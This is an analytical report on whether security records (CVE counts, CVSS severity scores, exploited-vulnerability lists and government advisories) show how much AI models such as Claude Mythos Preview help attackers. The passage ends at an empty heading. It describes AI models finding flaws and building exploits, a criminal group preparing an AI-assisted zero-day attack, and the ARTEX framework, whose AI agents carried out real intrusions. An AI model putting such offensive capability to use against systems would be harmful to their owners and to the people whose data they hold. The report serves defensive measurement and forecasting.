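# Security Advisories, Exploited-Vulnerability Lists and CVE Severity as Evidence of AI Cyber Uplift

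## What the signals are and how they relate to AI capability

Security organisations publish catalogues of known software flaws, scores for how serious each flaw is, notices from vendors and governments, and lists of the flaws that attackers have used. Defenders rely on these records to decide what to fix first. Since AI models became skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, people who study AI risk have also started to read the records as evidence of cyber uplift, which is how much more the same attackers can achieve with AI than without it. Much of what the public knows about AI models' hacking ability comes from the companies that build them, and the records seem to offer a check that those companies do not control.

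A disagreement from 2026 shows why these signals are hard to interpret. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a "leap" in the cyber skills of the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security firm VulnCheck, then reviewed the records for the first half of the year. The number of catalogued flaws had risen steeply, but the number that attackers exploited had not kept pace. Garrity concluded that AI's cyber capabilities had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today," but added that it was early, because evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after a flaw becomes public.

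These two positions can both be right. Anthropic described what a model could do in the company's own tests. Garrity counted what attackers had done, where someone had noticed and reported it. Several things have to happen before the model's ability can show up in Garrity's count, and this subject is mostly about working out what those things are and how often they don't happen.

### Terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in a program that someone can use to compromise a computer system's security. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the weakness this way. A patch is a change to the program that removes the weakness.

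Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee a working exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A specially built video frame makes the program write outside its allotted memory and crash, but the researchers, who work at Anthropic, expected that the flaw would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing flaws but almost always failed to write exploits unaided. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a model may turn a flaw into an "exploit primitive", a building block such as the ability to write to a chosen place in memory, and still be unable to combine several primitives into a complete attack.

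Once a vulnerability becomes public, it usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2026-1731, in a public catalogue. Many people also call the catalogued flaw a "CVE". The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard measure of a flaw's technical severity and runs from 0 to 10. The basic score reflects how easily an attacker could reach the flaw and how much damage could follow, but not whether anyone has attacked. An advisory is a notice in which a vendor or government agency tells users about a flaw and what to do about it.

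Exploited-vulnerability lists are narrower because they include only flaws for which the list-keeper has evidence of exploitation in the wild, meaning in a real attack and not only in a test or demonstration. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps one, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list (CISA KEV), and VulnCheck keeps a larger one, VulnCheck KEV.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. An n-day is one that they exploit after it has been disclosed and patched. N-day attacks work because many machines still run the unpatched version of the program. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to these attacks.

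AI developers often use "zero-day" in a looser sense. When Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had identified thousands of zero-days, it meant flaws that the software's developers had not known about, whether or not anyone had exploited them. That number is not comparable to a count of zero-day attacks.

### The attacker's chain

For an AI model's ability to end up as an entry on an exploited-vulnerability list, seven things have to happen in turn:

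1. *Ability.* The model can find flaws, write exploits or carry out other parts of an attack. Controlled tests measure this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Mythos Preview to be a step up over earlier leading models, according to the text reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

2. *Access.* Attackers can get hold of the model, or one like it. At launch Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and to organisations that maintain important software. A model that attackers cannot reach gives them no uplift, however capable it is.

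3. *Adoption.* Attackers decide that the model is worth using. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the evidence available to defenders, cites a study of underground forums in the first half of 2025 in which criminals were mostly sceptical of AI's value for attacks. That scepticism may well have faded since. But attackers whose existing methods still work have little reason to change them.

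4. *Use in an attack.* Someone turns the model's output on a real target. In a case that Google uncovered, a criminal group had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that an AI model had helped to find, and planned to use it on a mass scale. The Next Web reported that Google's own discovery of the flaw prevented the attack.

5. *Detection.* The victim, or a security company, notices the attack and works out which flaw the attacker used. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks zero-days, cautions that its yearly count for 2025 covers only the cases that somebody detected and disclosed, and that the count may change as past incidents come to light.

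6. *Report.* Whoever noticed tells others. Most victims do not: the same essay on visibility cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement.

7. *List entry.* The keeper of a list accepts the evidence and adds the flaw. VulnCheck watched attackers exploit two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, on decoy machines that it runs for this purpose. When Garrity wrote, CISA KEV contained neither.

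If any of these links breaks, the list can stay unchanged even though the model's ability is real. A flat list could mean that the developer exaggerated, that the model is as good as advertised but attackers do not have access to it, or that attackers are using it on flaws whose exploitation nobody has yet seen. The list alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, although the British tests make simple exaggeration less likely in the case of Mythos Preview.

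Some uplift produces none of these signals. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI has very likely contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfake fraud. A fake message that persuades an employee to hand over a password exploits no software flaw, so vulnerability lists don't record it.

### The defender's chain

The same ability can travel a different route. A researcher points a model at a piece of software and gets back a finding. The researcher reports it privately to whoever maintains the software, the maintainer writes a patch, the flaw receives a CVE, and an advisory tells users to update. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out much the same sequence, with a stage between report and remedy in which an analyst checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is. (CERT/CC is a US centre that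 coordinates such reports between researchers and vendors.)

This chain also breaks, mostly because its middle steps depend on human labour. Anthropic had professional reviewers check the most serious findings from Mythos Preview before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with reports. As a result, Carlini and colleagues wrote at launch, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found so far. At that point, outsiders could not look up the rest and had only the developer's claim that they existed. Anthropic did publish cryptographic hashes of some of them. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that reveals nothing about its contents but lets anyone confirm later that the document existed on the day the hash was published.

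The steps also don't always happen in the textbook order. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced flaws in Maven, a large repository of Java software, through report, fix, release and publication in the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds scores and product details to CVE records. The fixed version usually came out before the database entry, but in a minority of cases the entry came first, and users learned of a flaw when no fixed version was available. Some maintainers also fixed flaws without saying that the change was related to security. If nobody later requests a CVE for such a fix, the flaw is found and repaired but never appears in the CVE catalogue.

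### Where the chains meet and part

Both chains start from the same ability. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Anthropic says the skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, and that the same gains made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. A jump in ability should therefore affect both chains, though not necessarily equally or at the same speed. The records at the end of each chain also mean different things.

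In 2026 the defender's chain changed first and most. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the number of CVEs with high or critical severity jumped in the months after the Mythos announcement. The jump is good evidence that something had changed in how people find flaws, but poor evidence of harm, since a flaw that a defender finds and patches is one fewer for attackers to use. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) quotes two researchers at Cisco's Talos security unit, who wrote that "disclosure does not equal weaponization." If defenders work fast enough, exploitation could even fall while AI ability rises sharply.

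Defenders' work can also help attackers. A patch reveals where the flaw was, so an attacker who compares the old and new versions of a program can develop an exploit for machines that have not yet been updated. Greig (2026) gives an example in *Google*, a report for the news site The Record. An AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and the flaw became public in the ordinary way. Within four days Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and within a week five more. The flaw's presence on an exploited-vulnerability list does not show whether any of those attackers used AI themselves.

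Only the attacker's chain leads to harm, and even its last link does not measure that harm. Ability is what a model can do, use is what attackers do with it, and harm is what their victims lose. An exploited-vulnerability list records use, with one entry per flaw whether attackers used it to break into one server or ten thousand. The criminal group that Google stopped had the ability and the intent, but its planned attack harmed nobody.

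### Validity, independence and timeliness

Three properties decide how much a record can contribute to a forecast of AI's help to attackers.

A signal is valid if it moves when uplift moves. It can fail by staying flat while uplift grows, which can happen when the links described above are broken, or by rising for reasons unrelated to attackers. The second failure is common. The security blogger Jericho (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* that the count of exploited flaws in VulnDB, a commercial database, grew by almost 3,000 in about fifteen months. Much of that growth came from an effort to catalogue exploitation, including old cases. CVE counts have the same weakness. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) names AI as one cause of their growth, along with cleared backlogs and closer scrutiny of open-source projects that few people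 had examined before.

A signal is independent if it would exist without the developer's own actions. When an AI company scans a program, reports a flaw and later cites the resulting CVE, the CVE confirms that the flaw was real but provides little information about attackers. The number and timing of such CVEs also depend on what the company chose to scan and when it chose to report. An attack on a decoy machine run by a security firm is far more independent. However, independent signals are often less detailed. The clearest evidence of how attackers use AI is in the logs of companies that sell access to models, and according to the essay on visibility, these companies share their findings only when it suits them. Those logs also don't cover attackers who run downloaded models on their own machines.

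Timeliness is whether the signal arrives soon enough to affect a forecast. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, assembled dated public evidence on several thousand exploited vulnerabilities at Luxembourg's national incident response centre. For most of them, the earliest "exploitation date" was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. That date is only an upper bound on when exploitation began, because a catalogue lists a flaw after someone has seen it exploited, sometimes years after. This lag also means that attacks in the most recent months are undercounted, since some have not yet been recorded. Statisticians call this right truncation. The undercount is largest in the months just after a new model appears, which are the months forecasters most want to see.

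### Ground truth and indicators

Security records are better treated as an indicator of AI's effect on hacking than as the "ground truth" people sometimes hope for. Ground truth is the established correct answer against which other estimates are graded. An indicator is weaker evidence, because it tends to move with the thing of interest but may also move for other reasons or fail to move at all.

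The records come close to ground truth for some narrow statements. For example, a well-documented entry on an exploited-vulnerability list establishes that attackers had used that flaw by the date of the entry. But as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy stress, a lack of exploitation evidence does not establish that no exploitation occurred.

Cyber uplift is harder to measure because it is the difference between what attackers achieved with AI and what the same attackers would have achieved without it, and nobody can observe the latter. An uplift study approximates this comparison by giving some people access to a model and others only a baseline, such as ordinary internet access, then comparing how well they perform the same task. Public security records have no such control group. Bengio and colleagues note that a rise in attacks might reflect AI assistance, better detection or something unrelated, and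 that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow anyone to say which with confidence. The records are indicators of uplift, and some are much better than others.

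## CVE counts and severity scores

The number of new CVEs per month roughly quadrupled between January and November 2026, and the number of severe ones grew almost as fast. Some of this growth occurred because the organisations that write and score CVE records changed how they work during those months. AI is the obvious possible explanation for the rest.

### How a flaw becomes a record

The CVE Program began in 1999. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains it with sponsorship from CISA. The program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign identifiers. Most identifiers now come from CNAs other than MITRE, although a background page by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes MITRE as the main source.

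A vendor is usually the CNA for its own products. It publishes each record with an identifier, a description and, in most cases, a severity score. If no CNA covers the product, a "CNA of last resort" can publish the record instead. Records are dated by publication, which may be months after discovery, so a monthly CVE count is the number of records published that month.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes how new CVE records are processed. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies each new record within about an hour. Analysts then "enrich" the record by adding a severity score, a category for the type of weakness, references, and a machine-readable list of the affected products. Since May 2024, CISA has run a second enrichment program that does much of the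 same work. A single flaw can have scores from its CNA, CISA and NIST, and these may differ.

### How CVSS turns a flaw into a number

In version 3.1 of CVSS, the scorer answers eight questions. Four concern the difficulty of an attack: whether the attacker can come in over a network, whether the attack depends on special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something first. Three concern the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Each answer has a fixed weight, and when the damage does not spread, the formula is:

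Exploitability = 8.22 × network access × conditions × account × user action

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality)(1 − integrity)(1 − availability)]

Score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

A flaw with no impact scores 0. A flaw scores 9.8 if anyone can exploit it over the internet without an account, special conditions or help from a user, and it gives the attacker full control. The four exploitability weights (0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85) give 3.89, the three impact weights (0.56 each) give 5.87, and CVSS rounds the sum up. It calls scores of 9.0 and above "critical". If the attack does depend on special conditions, the 0.77 weight falls to 0.44 and the score falls to 8.1, which is "high" (7.0 to 8.9).

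Scorers sometimes disagree on the eight questions that determine a flaw's CVSS base score. For CVE-2026-25726, GitHub, which assigns CVEs for many open-source projects, judged that an attack needed special conditions, while a NIST analyst found none. They agreed on the other seven questions. For CVE-2025-65104, they agreed on only two of the eight. According to NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2026), the NIST analyst chose "network" as the attack vector for that flaw because there was too little information to say otherwise. NIST put GitHub's overall agreement with NIST analysts at 77.8% in late April.

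In its own test, the inspector general's office had three of its cybersecurity specialists score a random sample of flaws, with two of them analysing each flaw independently. The two specialists gave identical answers for only 8 of the 69 flaws they managed to analyse, or 12%. This is a strict test, since two sets of answers can differ and still lead to the same severity band. NIST also replied that its analysts train for months and double-check every score. Still, a change in who does the scoring can plausibly move a flaw across the line between "medium" and "high".

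The eight questions behind a severity score don't cover whether a flaw has been used in attacks or how many people run the software. A flaw in a plugin with two hundred users can therefore get the same 9.8 score as a flaw in Windows.

### NIST stops scoring everything

For years, researchers could get consistent scores from the NVD because NIST scored every flaw itself. In February 2024, the contract for NIST's analysts lapsed. The backlog of unprocessed records grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, even though NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, far more than in any earlier year. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025.

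On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every CVE in the NVD. AppSec Adventures' *NIST Shifts the NVD to a Risk-Based Model Under CVE Pressure* (2026) lists the three groups that now get priority: flaws under active exploitation, flaws that affect federal systems, and flaws in critical software. All other CVEs still appear in the NVD, but they are labelled "lowest priority" and have no date for enrichment. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own score when a CNA had already supplied one, and it moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

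This happened eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the method behind a severity chart built on NIST's own scores changes at almost exactly the point where a reader would look for an effect of AI.

Even before the change, such charts were limited by how many records NIST's analysts could process. The inspector general's office found that they had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. Suppose that one flaw in ten is critical and that analysts score 4,000 flaws a month. When 4,000 arrive, they label 400 as critical. When 17,000 arrive and the analysts pick 4,000 of them at random, they still label about 400 as critical, although the true number is 1,700. The chart stays flat, and the critical share of all records appears to fall from 10% to 2.4%.

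Something like this may explain the fall in the critical share reported in Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). It cites an analysis of NVD data by the security firm Zafran, in which the share fell from about 13% in 2024 to 7% in 2025, and Trend Micro expected it to fall further in 2026. But by the same analysis, the NVD had fully analysed only about 28% of the new CVEs of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset that uses the CNA's own score first and fills gaps with third-party scores, the critical share was 9.5% in 2024, 8.3% in 2025 and 10.7% in the first eleven months of 2026. The number of critical flaws in that dataset almost tripled, from 3,986 in all of 2025 to 11,346 in those eleven months.

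CNA-supplied scores have become much more common since 2021. In Epoch's table, 58% of the records from 2021 have no score, compared with 6% of those from 2025. Between those years, the number of high and critical records grew by a factor of 4.5, while the total number of records grew by a factor of 2.4. The high and critical count grew faster largely because more records had scores. Among records that had a score, the high and critical share fell from 52% to 44%.

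In the 2026 spike, by contrast, the unscored share stayed at about 6%, while the high and critical share of scored records rose to 54%. Missing scores can't explain that rise, although a shift in who supplies the scores might explain some of it. NIST officials told the inspector general's office that submitters may give biased scores, but did not provide evidence that this had happened. Vendors also know things about their products that NIST's analysts do not, so when their scores differ, the vendor's can be the better one.

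### Epoch AI's two analyses

Epoch AI produced the best-known severity chart of 2026 without using NIST's scores. For its first analysis, it took records from cve.org, the CVE Program's own repository, and kept only those from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla, to avoid noisy submissions from less reputable sources. It then counted the records rated high or critical (a CVSS score of at least 7.0) in each month. The June 2026 count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the Mythos Preview announcement. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* gives the June figure as about 1,500.

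Epoch AI updated the analysis with July data. It now put June at around 1,550 and July at around 2,500, about five times the pre-Mythos monthly high. The multiple for June fell from "more than 3.5" to "more than 3", mostly because the pre-Mythos high had risen from about 440 to about 490 as CNAs and others kept scoring and amending CVE records after publication. With June at 1,550, the old baseline gives a multiple of 3.5 and the new one gives 3.2.

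An 11% revision is small compared with a fivefold rise, but it means that the decimal places deserve little weight and that the June and July figures will probably change too.

Epoch also notes that its figures leave out flaws found but not yet disclosed, which Anthropic says number in the thousands for its own project alone, and that the spike may partly reflect greater interest in looking for bugs. The dataset's documentation also includes a warning about Linux, which became a CNA in February 2024 and then began to assign CVEs for thousands of bug fixes. Linux is one of the 21 organisations, so a change in how it assigns CVEs can shift the whole chart.

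Nor did the rise begin neatly in April. Across all CNAs, Epoch's table has 4,417 records for February, 5,923 for March and 5,649 for April, so the month of the announcement was slightly lower than the month before it. Epoch notes that people were already using Mythos Preview to find bugs before 7 April, which may account for some of the March increase. The steepest growth came later:

| Month (2026) | All CVEs | High or critical |
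|---|---|---|
| April | 5,649 | 2,561 |
| June | 7,815 | 4,125 |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 |
| October | 17,001 | 8,492 |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 |

These figures cover every CNA, so they are not comparable with the 1,550 and 2,500 from the 21 organisations.

The table's monthly counts from January to November total 106,057 CVEs. Other counters differ a little. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had reached 100,222 on 13 November and the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. Google's figures, as Greig reported them, start higher than Epoch's but rise more slowly. They roughly doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, while Epoch's almost tripled. CVE counts are clearly rising, but a forecaster who wants to measure how fast should use one counter throughout.

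### How much of the growth is bookkeeping

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which also maintains CVSS, publishes a yearly forecast of CVE counts. Its February 2026 forecast had a median of 59,427 for the year and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). In June, FIRST raised the forecast to about 66,000. Salivio (2026) reported in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* that disclosures were running 46.3% above the earlier projection.

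Those numbers don't fit together, since 66,000 is only 11% more than 59,427. The discrepancy arises because Jerry Gamblin, one of the two researchers behind FIRST's update, measured the excess against a model that projected 43,757 CVEs for 2026, fewer than were published in 2025 (*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, 2026). The first four months of 2026 brought 6,420 more CVEs than that model projected. Epoch's table shows an increase of 4,323, or 27%, over the same four months of 2025.

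Gamblin then broke down the extra CVEs by the CNA that assigned them. The breakdown compares January to April 2026 with the same months of 2025, so it should add up to the growth over 2025, not the excess over a forecast. In the table below, the named rows are Gamblin's, the totals come from Epoch's dataset, and "all others" is the total minus the named rows.

| CNA | Jan–Apr 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Change |
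|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (open-source advisories) | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack (WordPress plugins) | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |
| All others | 7,740 | 8,333 | +593 |
| Total | 15,941 | 20,264 | +4,323 |

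GitHub and VulnCheck together published 4,339 more CVEs than in 2025, slightly more than the total increase across all publishers. The year was running 6,420 CVEs ahead of Gamblin's model, and the increase at GitHub and VulnCheck equals 68% of that gap. All other publishers combined published about as many CVEs as the year before, because declines at Patchstack and MITRE offset increases at Chrome, Mozilla and others.

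Gamblin attributes most of GitHub's increase to expanded cataloguing. GitHub was assigning CVE numbers for the first time to a large stock of security advisories that had only GitHub identifiers. VulnCheck, acting as a CNA of last resort, was assigning numbers to flaws that no other CNA had claimed. Giving an old flaw a new number raises the CVE count without any new discovery.

Some evidence suggests that this does not explain all of GitHub's rise. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) found similarly steep increases at individual software suppliers. AppSec Adventures' summary of the same analysis, also titled *The First CVE Wave* (2026), notes that GitHub confirmed its own increase was spread over many reporters and projects, which rules out one prolific reporter as the cause. This spread is weaker evidence against backfilling, since a stock of old advisories would also cover many projects.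 Comparing the date of GitHub's original advisory with the date of the CVE for each record would settle the matter.

An estimate of the split for the spring can't be applied to the summer, because Gamblin's data end on 30 April and the spike that Epoch describes happened in June and July. The two sources also cover different organisations. Two CNAs, GitHub and VulnCheck, explain the growth in total CVEs up to April. But the 21 organisations in Epoch's count, which rose fivefold by July, don't include VulnCheck, and they include GitHub only for flaws in GitHub's own products.

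Data from later months also counted against the backfill explanation. Gamblin expected growth to level off as GitHub worked through its old advisories, and the revised model projected 5,593 CVEs for November, but the actual number was more than three times that. Another month like November would put the year's total above the upper end of FIRST's original 90% interval.

### What a fixed panel shows

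An analyst can better separate new findings from changes in record-keeping by following a fixed panel of products, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each month. The analyst chooses the products, and the CNAs responsible for them, before the rise begins and ignores everything else. This excludes GitHub's backfill, which concerns other products, and software that did not exist at the start. The analyst also uses one source of scores and one version of CVSS, removes flaws that had a public advisory before the period began, and compares the same months in different years.

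A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, comes fairly close to this. It covers twenty vendors, nearly the same group as Epoch's, and uses only the severity that each vendor gave its own flaws. High-severity disclosures rose from 433 in July 2025 to 2,363 in July 2026, and critical ones from 63 to 703.

Between the same two months, severe disclosures from Poleg's panel grew 5.5 times. In Epoch's table for all CNAs, high and critical records grew 3.3 times, from 1,667 to 5,421, and records of any severity grew 2.6 times. The panel grew much faster than the whole, whereas it should have grown more slowly if new cataloguing by GitHub and VulnCheck had been the main cause. This is the strongest evidence in the CVE data that people really were finding many more serious flaws in important software.

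The panel is imperfect because it fixes the vendors but not their products or disclosure habits. Vendors have much freedom over what they publish. In July 2026 the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, complained that other vendors report only the CVEs "that they feel like submitting". If a vendor starts publishing CVEs for internally discovered bugs that it used to fix without one, the count will jump in even the best panel. Gamblin, for example, attributes Chrome's increase to more frequent disclosure but doesn't say how much of it reflects new discoveries.

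Scoring habits can also drift. To check for this, the same people could rescore a random sample of the panel's flaws from 2025 and 2026, mixed together and with the dates removed. The sample would need to be large, because the inspector general's specialists often disagreed with each other.

### More searching, worse reports and more software

A real increase in discoveries could still come from more searching instead of better tools. If a vendor assigns ten times as many engineers to bug-hunting after reading about Mythos Preview, its CVE count will rise even if the model adds little. The two causes are hard to separate because AI makes searching easier, which leads to more of it. A CVE record doesn't include the hours or computing power that went into finding the flaw, so nobody can calculate the number of flaws found per unit of effort from the records alone.

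Many of the early finds may also come from a backlog. Some of the flaws that models find have been in the code for years, and the first thorough search of an old program can find many of them. Once vendors have fixed those, counts could fall even as the models continue to improve. High and critical CVEs dipped slightly in November, but one month is far too little to tell whether such a decline has started.

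Staffing also limits how many CVEs are published. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that a dip in published counts often means staff were on holiday or ill. Gamblin found that CNAs published 43% of the early 2026 CVEs on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, and that the busiest days occurred when several organisations released large batches at once. Weekly counts are therefore nearly useless for detecting the effect of a new AI model.

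CVE records also vary in quality. Two researchers who run similar models on the same code may find the same flaw, and if they report it to different CNAs, the flaw can briefly have two CVEs. Some records don't describe a security flaw. Jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, points to the Linux kernel team, which assigns CVEs on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug" and knows that some will turn out not to be vulnerabilities.

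In a September 2026 white paper, CISA announced a "Quality Era" for the CVE Program. The paper warns that faster vulnerability discovery exposes weaknesses in the system, particularly when submissions are uneven. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that the paper suggests measuring the share of records that meet defined criteria and how often records need correction after publication, but sets no targets or deadlines. Both measures would be useful here, since a rising correction rate would suggest that part of the growth in CVE counts comes from low-quality records. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that many of the proposed measures could be calculated today but that nobody shares them publicly. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, complained that a large and growing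 share of new records have no machine-readable identifier for the affected software. The missing identifiers also make a panel of fixed products harder to build.

Low-quality records probably matter less for Epoch's and Poleg's charts than for the overall total. A large vendor sees all reports about its own product and can merge duplicates before it assigns a CVE. It also has little reason to rate a harmless bug in its own software as critical.

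Finally, there is more software to find flaws in. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that was new in 2026, had 495 CVEs in the first half of the year by Kroah-Hartman's count, more than Oracle or Adobe. That is only about 4% of the increase in all CVEs from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. It would take many more products like OpenClaw to explain the rise, and new products can't explain why so many more serious flaws were found in established vendors' existing products.

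### From discovery to attack

There is strong evidence that discovery sped up in 2026. Severe disclosures rose several times over at vendors that were already publishing CVEs, the share of CVEs without a severity score barely changed, and the best-documented changes in record-keeping happened elsewhere. AI probably caused most of the speedup, but this is less certain. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing", but this is an expert's judgement, not a count. CNAs do not have to record which tool found a flaw.

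The spike is much weaker evidence about attackers, since vendors and researchers would have produced much the same records whether criminals were using equally good models or none. It suggests that finding serious flaws in major software has become easier for anyone with access to a good enough model, including attackers. But VulnCheck put the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4% in November, roughly the same as before the spike.

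## Security advisories from vendors and governments

A CVE record identifies a flaw. Vendors and governments publish advisories when they want people to act on a problem. Someone has to decide that the problem is worth readers' time, so the number of advisories depends heavily on who makes that decision and what prompts it.

People use the word "advisory" for documents that differ so much as evidence that a combined count of them has no clear meaning. In a patch bulletin, a vendor announces fixes for its own products. In a specific alert, a government agency warns about a particular flaw, tool or series of attacks. In a general warning, an agency describes a broader trend, such as attackers' growing use of AI.

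### Patch bulletins

A vendor issues a patch bulletin when it has fixes ready. It needs to know that the flaws are real and that the fixes work, but it doesn't need evidence of an attack. Microsoft's security response centre judges which flaws warrant a security update, and the company releases most fixes together on the second Tuesday of each month. It releases fixes on other days mainly when attackers are already using a flaw.

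Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, a higher total than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft attributed the volume to language models. If each flaw had its own CVE, as is usual, Microsoft accounted for about 8% of the CVEs that Epoch AI counted worldwide that month.

The October figure measures how many fixes Microsoft finished and released, which can differ a lot from how many flaws it found that month. Suppose a vendor finds and fixes 100 flaws every month by ordinary means. In July it also runs an AI scanner over its old code and finds another 1,200, and its engineers need until October to write and test those fixes. The monthly count is 100 from July to September, 1,300 in October and 100 again in November. On a chart, discovery appears to surge in October and then fall back,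 although the scan took place in July. If the vendor spread the extra fixes evenly from October to January, the chart would instead show four months at 400, even though attackers' abilities are the same in both cases.

The unit of counting can also change. Until 2017 Microsoft published numbered bulletins, each of which could cover several flaws (MS17-010 covered six). It then moved to a database with one entry per flaw, so a chart of "Microsoft advisories" that runs through 2017 shows a jump caused by the new format. News reports can still give different totals for the same month, because some include fixes that Microsoft's browser inherits from Google's Chromium project and others don't.

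Microsoft's explanation for the October volume deserves some weight because the company is in a good position to know how its staff found the flaws, although it also sells AI security products. However, a vendor's success with an AI scanner may overstate how much the same model would help attackers. Microsoft can run a model on the Windows source code, while most attackers have only the compiled program, which is harder to analyse.

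The individual entries are more useful than the total. For each flaw, Microsoft credits whoever reported it and marks whether exploitation had been detected by the time of release. A month with 1,400 fixes and two exploited flaws would be much less alarming than one with 100 fixes and twenty exploited flaws.

### Alerts about a specific flaw or campaign

A government agency issues a specific alert when its staff judge that readers need to act and might not act if only the vendor told them to. The evidence may come from the vendor, another agency or the issuing agency's own work with victims.

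Agencies differ greatly in how selective they are. CERT-EU, which protects the European Union's institutions, numbers its advisories and had reached number 22 for the year by 18 November 2026. By then the CVE Program had published about 100,000 records. CERT-EU's count depends on how many notices its staff think readers should get, so it could hardly reflect a doubling in discovered flaws.

CISA publishes far more often. *Cyber Security Headlines, Official Warnings and Threat Levels*, from the news aggregator ai-today.org, lists ten CISA alerts on IT systems from 17 to 30 November. Eight only announce additions to CISA KEV, the agency's list of exploited flaws. They cover 29 flaws in total, with ten in one notice and one in another. The other two alerts are an urgent call to patch Java and a general warning about AI-driven attacks. CERT-EU issued a Java advisory a day after CISA. If both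 concern the same flaw, as seems likely, a count across agencies records one event twice.

Some alerts concern a tool or a campaign instead of a flaw. On 13 November the FBI issued one about ARTEX, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out an intrusion. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that malicious use had begun by August 2026 and describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. It adds that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

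Much of this FBI alert compiles other people's work, and most of its claims carry numbered source notes. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, attributes one prominent figure to the security firm Censys, which is that more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels are exposed on the internet. The claim closest to cyber uplift is that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated campaigns, and the FBI supports it with two source notes and no comparison of its own. A forecaster who had already read the underlying reports would therefore learn less from the alert than they might expect from an FBI publication.

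An alert's wording can matter more than its existence. In the copy on the FBI's website, a compromise of ConnectWise's backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. In the version that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted on 19 November, it "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to the same number. The FBI seems to have revised the sentence at some point. A count of alerts would not show the difference between thousands of possible break-ins and thousands of attempts, because either version counts as one alert.

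### Changes in how CISA publishes alerts

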